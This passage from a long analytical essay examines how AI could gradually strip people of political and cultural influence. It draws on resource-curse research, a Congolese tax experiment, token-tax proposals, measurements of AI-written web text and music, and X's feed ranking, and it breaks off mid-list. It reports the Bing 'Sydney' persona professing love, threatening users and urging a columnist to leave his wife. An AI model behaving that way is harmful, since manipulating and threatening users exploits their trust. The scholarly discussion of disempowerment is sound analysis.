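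*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared the democracy scores of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their exports of oil and other fuels five years earlier. It controlled for each country's income, previous score, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For every percentage point of national income that came from fuel exports, the score was about 0.035 points lower. In Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports made up around 45 per cent of national income, this amounts to about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other crops were not. This fits the theory, since farming employs far more people for the same value of exports and less of the money goes directly to the state.

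Ross then looked for the reasons. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending, which can buy off discontent, reduced it by 7 per cent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. These rough tests suggest that freedom from taxation explains only a modest part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years.

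Oil producers differ from other countries in other ways, such as their colonial past, and comparing countries with each other can make those differences look like an effect of oil. A safer method is to compare each country with its own history. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Many of their estimates even pointed to a benefit.

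In a reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s a few large foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, which by one estimate raised their share of the profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate before 1980, but after that those without much oil did so more than twice as often.

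The timing supports the theory, because oil could free governments from their citizens only once governments had the money. The estimated size of the effect is hard to rely on, because it depends heavily on which year is used for the change. If the change came in 1980, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over the next five years. If it came in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points.

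Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that oil has any general effect on democracy. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, and outcomes in Africa and Southeast Asia have been mixed. Smith and Waldner attribute most of the evidence for a curse to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, which include small principalities that survived as separate states. When they correct for this survival, they no longer find a curse. They also see signs that oil has helped some new democracies last.

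The evidence best supports the view that oil money helps some existing autocracies survive. Andersen and Ross cite other research that found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democratic. This is weaker support than the first claim requires, but oil is also a weaker test than AI would be, because an oil state can do without its citizens' taxes but still needs soldiers, clerks and police. No country has yet been able to do without all of these at once, so nobody knows whether the effects would add up.

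### A tax experiment in Kananga

Causes are hard to separate in the oil studies because they compare whole countries. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied a single city where the people to be taxed were chosen at random. In 2015 the Democratic Republic of Congo split up its provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its revenue fell by 40 per cent, according to its finance minister. In response, it tried for the first time to collect property tax from ordinary households.

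The government chose 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods at random for the first round of tax collection, in 2016. Collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked most owners for about $2, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. The other 178 were to wait until the following year. Violence kept Weigel's interviewers out of one district, and a few neighbourhoods had no homes, so the final comparison covered 356.

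In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 per cent of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Weigel counted how many people attended a public meeting with officials or delivered a written evaluation of the government to a box in the city centre. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do at least one of these, an increase of 31 per cent. They also spent 43 per cent more on taking part, counting fares and lost time. On average, eight months had passed since the tax campaign reached them, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

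People who had paid were no more likely to take part than registered neighbours who hadn't. In most of the comments at the meetings, people offered to pay in future if the government provided better services or a more inclusive politics. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because some of those who came had already paid and had nothing left to withhold that year. Weigel also found that the campaign made the government look more capable, which may have persuaded people that it was worth talking to.

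The experiment is good evidence that people demand more from a government that tries to tax them. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, reports that case studies, surveys and laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. But Weigel measured what citizens asked for, so the experiment does not directly test the first claim, which is about what rulers concede. It also does not show what happens when a government stops taxing people who are used to paying. They might lose interest in politics, or keep the habits and organisations they had built up.

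### Norway, Botswana and pensioners

Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is among the most democratic countries in the world. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, points out that when Norway found oil it already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy, sound courts and a critical press. Its voters could therefore insist on a share of the money, and the state's investment fund now holds over $300,000 for each of them.

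Norway shows that resource wealth doesn't inevitably make a government ignore its people, and that institutions can survive when a government no longer depends entirely on its people for revenue. This doesn't refute the argument about AI, because the other 70 per cent of Norway's revenue comes largely from people who work and spend, and Norwegians staff its army and ministries.

Botswana's democracy is harder to explain. In Ross's figures for the mid-1990s, the country relied on mineral exports more than any other did, at 35 per cent of national income. Its democracy was only about a year old when prospectors found the country's first large diamond deposit in 1967, so long experience with elections can't explain why it survived. Botswana kept holding elections, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Historians often credit an older tradition of public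 assemblies at which chiefs had to listen to criticism. If they are right, a government's habit of listening may matter more than how long the country has had a parliament.

Pensioners are a different problem for the argument. States don't need them to work, but politicians court them because they vote. British governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. According to the Census Bureau, 76 per cent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24.

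But pensioners also have allies among workers, most of whom have parents on a pension and expect to draw one themselves. A government that cut pensions would therefore anger people whose work it relied on. Under maximal automation, pensioners would have no allies whose work the government needed.

Kuwait comes closer to that situation. Oil pays for most of what the state does, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Since 1963, citizens have elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws. The ruling family suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986. It returned both times, the second time after Iraq had invaded and a foreign coalition had restored the monarchy. In 2024 the emir suspended it once more, for up to four years. The suspensions suggest that Kuwaitis' votes had some force, but voters couldn't stop the emir from suspending the parliament they had elected.

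### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory of rentier states to AI. They think artificial general intelligence would resemble oil more than the steam engine. Steam engines made workers more productive, so owners and governments gained by training workers and keeping them healthy. Oil brings in money with few workers, so the people who control it have less to gain from everyone else. In Drago and Laine's view, governments and companies invest in people because people either bring in money or can threaten those in power.

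Drago and Laine extend the theory to companies. A software firm offers free meals and generous parental leave to keep staff it would struggle to replace, and it would have no reason to continue once AI wrote the software. They also answer the common objection that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a person. Governments pay for schools partly because educated children grow up to be productive taxpayers, and without that return schools may lose their funding even if parents prefer human teachers.

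They expect the curse of AI to be worse than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to educate people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on company profits supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a sharp rise in that share would be a warning. But this signal could be misleading. Ireland gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, much of it from a few foreign multinationals, and it remains a democracy that also taxes its workers. A fall in the share of revenue from wages would be a more reliable warning.

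The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which have had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. An autocrat ruled each country for decades. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences mainly by whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and built clinics and schools.

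Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so revenue alone can't explain the difference. The theory can explain it if a ruler also counts as dependent on people who are able to revolt. On that view, automating armies and police is more worrying than automating offices. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much less likely to succeed. They conclude that an autocracy with such technology would probably abandon its people, and that democracy has to be in place before the technology arrives.

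### A state that keeps its elections

Suppose the bus driver, who now lives on a stipend, votes for a party that promises to raise it, and the party wins. The new minister asks an AI system what the budget allows, and the system drafts a bill several thousand pages long. Members of parliament can't read it in time, so they ask other AI systems for summaries and pass it. Software then works out who qualifies and rejects the driver's claim. She appeals, and an automated tribunal rejects her appeal under a clause that no person has read.

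Nobody in this story has rigged an election or broken a law. The driver still chooses between parties, the minister still signs the bill, and both may believe they decided what it contained. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to do many things well, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. Disempowerment would be relative at this stage, but it would become absolute if people could no longer follow the rules they lived under, or if the state came to treat human decisions as a security risk and removed them.

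Small parts of this have already happened. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters, and a councillor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law was short enough for the councillors to read, and they presumably agreed with it. The danger grows as machine-written laws become longer and more numerous, because a parliament can check one but perhaps not ten thousand.

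Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a more serious precedent, although it used simple arithmetic and no AI. The welfare agency's software spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, compared it with what they had reported each fortnight and demanded money back when the figures differed. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The method was unlawful, gave wrong answers for anyone with irregular work and produced false debts for more than 400,000 people. A court case forced the government to abandon the scheme, and the government later repaid the money. Claimants, lawyers, journalists and judges put it right. If software also ran the court, claimants would have fewer places to take their complaint.

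However, officials can also abuse their discretion, as registrars in the American South did when they turned away Black voters. Software that applied the same rules to everyone would have been harder to misuse in this way. Whether it might be wise to hand such decisions to good enough AI is a separate dispute. Human influence depends mainly on whether people can find out why a decision went against them and get someone to change it.

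### Who would still be in charge

Tom Davidson expects a few human owners to receive the income from automation, and he thinks political power would also stay in human hands. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he agrees that governments could lose their reason to serve citizens who do no useful work, but thinks that the people who run the government and the largest AI companies would keep their power. He can't see how gradual disempowerment would take power from Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI laboratories if AI systems reliably did what they were told. These people would have excellent advice, including warnings about their own loss of control. There are only a few dozen of them, and they would deal with one another often enough for their agreements to hold. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite reliable AI is ten times less likely than extreme power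 concentration or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI.

In an online exchange about the paper, its defenders replied that leaders have less freedom than this suggests, because a prime minister who neglects the power of the state, or a chief executive who neglects growth, is soon replaced by someone who doesn't. In one defender's simple model, two rival groups each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible within a week, but the second adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The first group wins because it has no such limit, and its own people may no longer be in charge either.

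The model works only if keeping humans in charge is enough of a disadvantage to decide the contest. That might be true for two trading firms that respond to the market in milliseconds, but a leader who takes a day to approve a plan probably won't lose the country when both sides are nuclear powers. Davidson himself describes a scenario that he found more convincing than he expected. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete using AI that is slightly unreliable but doesn't seek power, and cautious competitors fall behind because they deploy less of it. This version depends on technical failure as well as competition.

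Davidson's objection is therefore strong about the people at the top. The bus driver loses her influence either way, but the objection affects what she should ask for while she still has some. If the danger is a small elite, she needs limits on what leaders may do with automated police and ministries. If competition would eventually leave the elite without influence too, she also needs rival states and companies to agree on limits.

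### AI representatives

If laws become too long to read and decisions too fast to follow, people could have AI systems read the laws and track the decisions for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many oversight problems would be solvable if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. The driver's AI could read the bill before the vote, work out that it would take away her stipend and tell her which members of parliament to write to.

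A critic of Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea in the same online exchange. The critic argued that people would surely ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead, and would choose something else if they learned it would leave them powerless. This would take no public spirit and little coordination, in the critic's view, because shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their own power. The critic also argued that it wouldn't slow anyone down, since people could let their representatives make the decisions as long as people still decided how to spend the proceeds.

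One reply was that the adviser might not be free to give useful help. If asked how to escape a slow loss of power, it might say that the government needs radical reform but refuse to help bring it about, because its overseers treat such help as a threat to the state. Whether that happens depends on who builds and supervises the adviser. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to give them an adviser that could organise opposition to it.

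Even a loyal AI representative would solve only part of the problem. It could make people's votes count for more by helping them understand what they were voting on and helping millions of them act together, which is often the hardest part of politics. But it couldn't give the government a reason to fear their displeasure, just as even a good lawyer can do little before a court that doesn't have to follow the law. AI representatives would therefore help most in countries where elections and courts still constrained the government, and they would help more if people had them before those constraints weakened.

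### Taxing AI early

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax based on the same reasoning about timing. A token is the small unit of text, often part of a word, that companies use to measure and bill the use of language models. A token tax would add a percentage to that bill. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that charged $1 for using its model would owe the government 10 cents.

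Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters or data centres, and countries without their own AI companies would receive some of the money. To catch companies that under-report, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system itself. The proposal does not yet solve the problem of models that run on a user's own machines.

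They want governments to pass such taxes before they "lose all incentives to do so". The incentive is strong now because automation threatens taxes on work, which are the largest source of revenue in many countries. A government that waited until AI companies supplied most of its income might find it harder to impose terms on them.

Irwin, Wu and Barez warn that states living on taxes from AI would lose their reason to attend to citizens, as rentier states do. But the token tax they propose would keep such a state solvent without making it need its citizens. It would also do little to preserve jobs. If an AI system does for $5 what a person does for $100, a 10 per cent tax raises its price to $5.50. The proposal also exempts AI that businesses use to produce other things, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the replacement.

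An early tax would help people keep their influence only if the law also gave them a firm claim on the money. Alaska's voters created a permanent fund for oil revenue by constitutional amendment in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from it. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. Alaskans still receive a dividend, and cutting it is risky for any politician there, but Alaskans can also vote and the state needs their labour.

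## How culture could come to be shaped by machines

Alaskans can defend their dividend partly because most of them believe it belongs to them. People learn such beliefs from parents, colleagues, songs and newspapers, and they vote and spend accordingly. If machines came to supply most of what people read and hear, people could keep all their formal means of control but use them to pursue goals that machines had shaped.

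### Why ruinous ideas tend to die out

A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or work that people can copy and that competes with others for attention and adoption. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson borrowed mathematics from population biology to study how variants spread. A cook may copy a recipe because it tastes good, because all her neighbours make it, or because a cook she admires does. Recipes that people readily copy become common and the rest disappear, without anyone planning it.

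Variants also need carriers who live long enough to pass them on. The Shakers, an American religious movement, gave up sex and could grow only by winning converts and taking in orphans. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have a handful today. In a village that stopped storing grain for the winter, the new habit would have died out faster, because many of the villagers would have starved.

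This limit has always been loose. Smoking kills up to half of the people who don't quit, but usually after decades in which others can pick up the habit. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for about a thousand years and still spread, because it helped daughters marry and left them able to spin and have children. Boyd and Richerson showed that a cultural variant can spread even if its carriers have fewer children because of it, provided people learn it from teachers and colleagues as well as from parents. A culture can therefore persist while badly harming people, as long as enough of them survive and keep working.

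Under maximal automation, people would no longer have to keep working. Davidson rejects much of the case for gradual disempowerment, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he agrees that the need for productive people has limited the forms culture takes, and that cultural change is more frightening once that need disappears.

A song has to be written, chosen, passed on and listened to. The printing press and the radio took over only the passing on. AI can write the song and pick its audience, and some software now plays songs that nobody hears. As long as people do one of these jobs, they can still filter what the machines do. For example, when the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, professionals studied its strange moves, chose to copy the ones that won games and became more inventive themselves.

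### Different selection and faster selection

Machines could change which variants succeed, and they could change how quickly variants succeed. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose people come to believe that it is better never to leave the house. If half a town acted on this idea today, the buses would stop, the shops would run out of food, and the idea would soon look foolish. In a fully automated town, machines would deliver the food, so the idea's spread would depend only on how attractive people found it. Other cultural variants might spread with no human audience. AI agents already write instructions and reports for one another, and a writing style that helps them finish tasks can become standard even if people can't follow it.

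Faster cultural change could do harm even if the process that filters it stays the same. A campaign manager might try three slogans in a week, while software can try thousands in a day and keep the ones that work. Societies correct their mistakes much more slowly. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but about 45 per cent of British adults still smoked in 1974, and it took another half century of taxes, advertising bans and example to bring that down to about 12 per cent. If an equally harmful habit appeared in a new form every month, people would still be learning to avoid the first when the hundredth arrived. Corrections could also spread faster, but that would help less with harms that take decades to show than with those people can see quickly, such as a dangerous diet.

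*Memetic Capture* describes two further pressures. The first is that models learn mostly from text in a few dominant languages, which skews their output. The second is that this output becomes training material for later models, so a habit of expression could in principle last through several generations of models without anyone choosing to keep it.

### The Sydney persona

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot took on a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the product. It told some users that it loved them and threatened others, and it urged Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. Users shared prompts that produced the persona, newspapers printed the transcripts, and within weeks the web contained a lot of text from which later models could learn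 to imitate it.

*Memetic Capture* calls this a small example of culture spreading through AI training, and states that people could readily prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. The evidence for that is thin, because the paper relies on a blog post from the month the persona appeared, when no model could yet have learned from the coverage. A model that plays Sydney on request may also just be playing a role, as it would if asked to play Hamlet. Better evidence would be a model that adopted the persona without being asked, and did so more often than a similar model trained only on older text.

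People also did most of the spreading, because they were curious about Sydney and found it funny or alarming. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which made the persona much harder to reach. AI training may have given Sydney a way to persist, but people still selected it and then curbed it.

### How much text machines write

Three recent studies used similar software to estimate how much of the web AI has written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saved between 2019 and 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published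 sites from the Internet Archive.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Any language, at least 500 characters of text | 24% | August 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% | July 2026 |
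| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | 35% | Mid-2025 |

The 10 and 33 per cent figures differ widely even though they come from the same archive, a month apart, and largely from the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues' 10 per cent is the share of pages the detector flagged. To reach 33 per cent, Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with hardly any text, about 42 per cent of the total, and then correct for the detector's mistakes. If all the AI text were on the remaining pages, and the detector missed 28 per cent of it, these two adjustments would raise the 10 per cent to about 24. Different thresholds for calling a page AI-written may explain much of the remaining gap.

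The correction works like this. A detector flags the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it gets wrong:

flagged share = AI share × detection rate + human share × false alarm rate.

On one English benchmark, the main detector caught 72 per cent of AI texts. Visokay and colleagues measured its false alarm rate on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text, and it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages. At these rates, if the detector flags 20 per cent of pages, the true share is about 23 per cent. But it also flagged 28.5 per cent of old pages that mixed English with another language, so an uncorrected count of such pages would be very unreliable. In other languages it caught only about 36 per cent of AI texts, and the test texts came from 2023 models. The estimate for English is therefore much more reliable than the estimate for the rest of the web.

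Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, compared its detector with a commercial one and found that they agreed on 96 per cent of pages. But most pages are written by humans, so two detectors that labelled nearly every page "human" would agree almost as often. On a measure that allows for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.61. Both detectors also came from the same company.

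All of these figures include text that AI only edited. If a restaurant owner has a chatbot tidy up her menu, her site counts the same as one that nobody wrote, although she still decided what to put on it. The growth is also concentrated on sites like hers. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which includes hair salons and a dog-walking service, and on 11.6 per cent in the group that includes Wikimedia and the European Union. The share was under 6 per cent on American government sites. People probably still write most of the text on the web's most influential pages, but the share of all pages with AI text has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

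### Music and video

Deezer, a French streaming service, scans new music for the traces that song generators leave. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all its new music. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening. Up to 85 per cent of that listening was fraudulent in 2025, meaning that people used bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. If AI tracks had a 3 per cent share and 85 per cent of it was fraudulent, genuine listening to them would be less than half a per cent of the total.

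The fraud pays because many services divide a pool of money among artists according to their share of streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Software writes a song, other software plays it, and human musicians lose part of their pay unless the service catches the fraud, as Deezer tries to. A human fraudster still collects the money, so this is hardly machine culture running on its own, but it shows that a cultural work can already make money without anyone hearing or enjoying it.

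Listeners can't easily tell AI music from human music. Deezer played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97 per cent couldn't tell which was which. Random labelling would get all three right one time in eight, so the listeners did worse than chance, perhaps because they took most songs to be human. A year later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while nearly 57 per cent of 53,000 people who had just moved to Deezer had at least one such track. The two figures come from different groups, and one song among hundreds is easy to overlook. Deezer also sells its detector, so it gains from public concern. Its counts leave out songs made with only some help from AI, which its chief executive called harder to detect (*Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*,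 Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

Evidence on video is much thinner. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 search results for chosen terms on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. Researchers judged by eye that about 25 per cent of the TikTok posts and 5 per cent of the Instagram posts contained AI imagery. Search results are a poor guide to everything people watch, and human judges will miss the most convincing fakes.

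### Whether people are starting to write and speak alike

Words that chatbots favour have become more common on the web. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of these words, including "delve" and "tapestry", and found about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and about 26 in early 2026. Nearly all of the increase had happened by early 2024, although the amount of AI text kept growing after that. Later models may use these words less, or people may have learned to delete them.

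A change in speech would be better evidence of an effect on people than a change in writing, because written text may be pasted from a chatbot. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied transcripts of about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers were probably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, but the researchers later found a similar rise in conversational podcasts, where scripts are less common. Even so, picking up a word is a small change, and people have always picked up words from what they read.

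Experiments give clearer evidence about writing. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write a very short story, and let some of them see story ideas from an AI model first. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas produced stories that readers rated about 8 per cent more novel than those written without AI ideas. But stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were about 11 per cent more alike than stories by writers who had seen none.

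Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI system that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American style. An Indian who typed "S" to begin the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan might be offered the name of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal instead. Participants could reject suggestions, but doing so took time, so the tool saved Indians less work than it saved Americans.

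The evidence for the web as a whole is less clear. Dolezal and colleagues scored how similar texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. AI sites scored 0.070 against one another and human sites 0.053, which makes AI sites about a third more alike but still very varied. They may be more alike simply because they cover fewer subjects. Content was also more uniform in months with more AI text, but with only 33 months of data, anything else that changed steadily over the period would show the same pattern. The study found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 per cent of the Americans it surveyed believed there had been one.

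AI can also add variety where there was little to begin with. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites of news articles made coverage more varied where outlets had all covered a story in much the same way, but less varied where coverage already differed. But rewrites by one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also lost information, dropping the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human rewrites did.

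### Living as a minority culture

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures that flourish but have little influence in the modern states around them. The Sámi of northern Norway, for example, have their own schools, broadcaster and elected parliament. In 2021 Norway's supreme court ruled that two wind farms on Sámi grazing land violated the herders' right to practise their culture. The turbines kept running while the government negotiated, and the herders eventually accepted settlements that left the wind farms in place. Human culture might survive similarly in a world of machines, keeping its songs and festivals but having little influence over what gets built.

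The comparison with Indigenous peoples is too gloomy in one respect, since they lost most of their influence through conquest and forced schooling, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require. It is too hopeful in another, because a Sámi herder can learn Norwegian, read the law and win in court, while people might be unable to follow a machine culture that changed every hour.

Cultural disempowerment is complete when people can no longer take part in the culture they depend on, or when that culture harms them and they can't change it. An extreme case would be a belief that people ought to make way for better minds. In the past, such a belief would have died out with the community that acted on it, but machines could keep repeating it after its last human followers had gone.

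### Whether human buyers would stay in charge

Davidson thinks people would keep control of culture as long as they kept control of money, because they would still choose what to pay for even if machines supplied most of what they watched and read. He also argues that others, including later generations, would copy people who chose culture that was good for them, because those people would do well while people exploited by machine-made culture would visibly do badly and lose status. He doesn't regard this as proof that culture would stay healthy, and he concedes that very hostile cultures could develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protections.

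Deezer's figures seem to support him, since AI songs make up about half of new music on peak days and almost none of what people choose to hear. But the low share of listening is partly a result of Deezer's policy of removing fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, which means listeners mostly have to look for them. A service that recommended AI music because it owed less in royalties might find much higher demand.

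Buyers also have unequal influence over culture, and the inequality would grow if nearly all income went to the owners of capital. Media funded by advertising would have little reason to please people with almost nothing to spend, so "human demand" could come to mean the tastes of the rich.

The argument from imitation relies on people's tendency to copy the successful, which is one of Boyd and Richerson's own mechanisms. Copying works if people can see who is flourishing and tell why. For example, British doctors were among the first to give up smoking, and many patients followed. The harm from a feed or a flattering chatbot may be harder to trace, and the people who look most successful on a screen may look that way because of the same software. Imitation also takes time, so if machines changed the culture every month, people could be copying habits that had once made someone successful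 but no longer worked.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that economists usually take what consumers want as given, but that culture largely determines it. He argued that overwhelming power over what culture offers is therefore also power over demand. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have hardly any money but influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made the culture, and that Musk's ideas had not stopped him being exceptionally productive. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. Companies competing to make the most clickable posts would have human owners, but those owners would publish whatever got the most clicks.

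Demand could drift towards machine-made culture even while people kept getting nearly what they asked for. Suppose listeners want 3 per cent of their music to be machine-made. Software replaces a tenth of the human songs they would pick with machine-made ones, and each year their taste moves a fifth of the way from what they wanted towards what they heard. The share they want rises by less than 2 percentage points a year, but after 35 years it is just over half and still rising. If something else, such as having friends who play in bands, also pulls their taste back each year by 2 per cent of the distance it has moved from its starting point, the share never gets much above half. The outcome depends on which pull is stronger, and finding out would require evidence on whether recommendations change what people want.

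Another commenter made an argument that supports Davidson better than the one about imitation. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because no writer on their side was as witty. If AI made witty writing cheap to produce, groups that defended human interests could match their opponents' appeal with a hundredth of the budget, and people could choose between equally entertaining arguments. This would remove the advantage of producing more content. It would help much less if software chose which arguments people saw.

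### Governing machine-made culture

*Memetic Capture*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, expresses doubt that boycotts and elections can protect people from a change in their own values, and proposes regulating new systems before they reach the public. Governments would measure human influence over culture. Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding rules, and regulators would turn these into standards for AI companies. An international body would coordinate the standards between countries.

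The measure is a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1: how much of the culture people consume is human-made, how much of its selection people oversee, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human culture. If a country scores 0.98, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.80, in that order, its total is 0.71 with equal weights. If the assembly gives selection 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the total falls to 0.34. Sahoo wants each assembly to set its own weights, which is more democratic than leaving them to experts but makes the totals almost useless for comparing countries, so the four separate numbers would be more informative.

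A review would begin when any of the four numbers fell by more than a set amount within 12 months. If the limit were 5 percentage points, a number that fell by 4 points every year would fall by 40 points in a decade without triggering a review. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against gradual change. Sahoo proposes a fixed minimum for variety, and the other three numbers need one too. Even the minimum for variety could fall over time, because it depends on how varied human culture is. Sahoo acknowledges that regulators would have to adjust it if AI made human culture more uniform.

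A more basic difficulty is that the assemblies' members are chosen by lot, so if people can't tell that machines have changed their values, the members can't either. To address this, Sahoo proposes that they rule on each new kind of system before its release, but by then they would already have used feeds and chatbots for years. They might also approve of machine-made culture, and Sahoo accepts that the framework would have to respect that choice.

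Requiring approval in advance is also dangerous because it would give public authorities a veto over new ways of making and sharing culture. A government that no longer needed its citizens could use that veto against its critics. Less risky parts of the plan could go ahead alone, such as requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines and giving communities a say over the use of their cultural materials in AI training.

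Labels and filters are more modest measures still. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 80 per cent of people wanted labels on AI music and 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Both would strengthen Davidson's argument from demand, because people can't favour human musicians if they don't know which ones are human. But labels and filters depend on detectors, which perform poorly on work that people and machines make together. Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human work instead, with a cryptographic record of where a text came from. Such a record could prove that a particular person published a text, but that person could still have copied it from a chatbot.

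## What engagement-optimising algorithms optimise

Listeners who prefer human musicians still have to come across them, and on most services that depends on a recommender system tuned to increase engagement. How much its recommendations differ from what users want is relevant to the fear that AI systems would pursue their instructions too ruthlessly.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case, because it has published much of the code behind its main feed, called For You. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the version from August 2026, describes roughly what happens when someone like the bus driver opens the app:

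1. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble things she has responded to.
2. For each post, a model predicts about sixty reactions, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it or report it.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the total. A stranger's post keeps 75 per cent of its score, for example, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent.
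5. It sorts the posts, removes any that break the rules and shows her 35.
6. It records what she does. Her recent responses affect which posts it gathers next time, and X can use them to retrain the model.

The third step is the core of the procedure:

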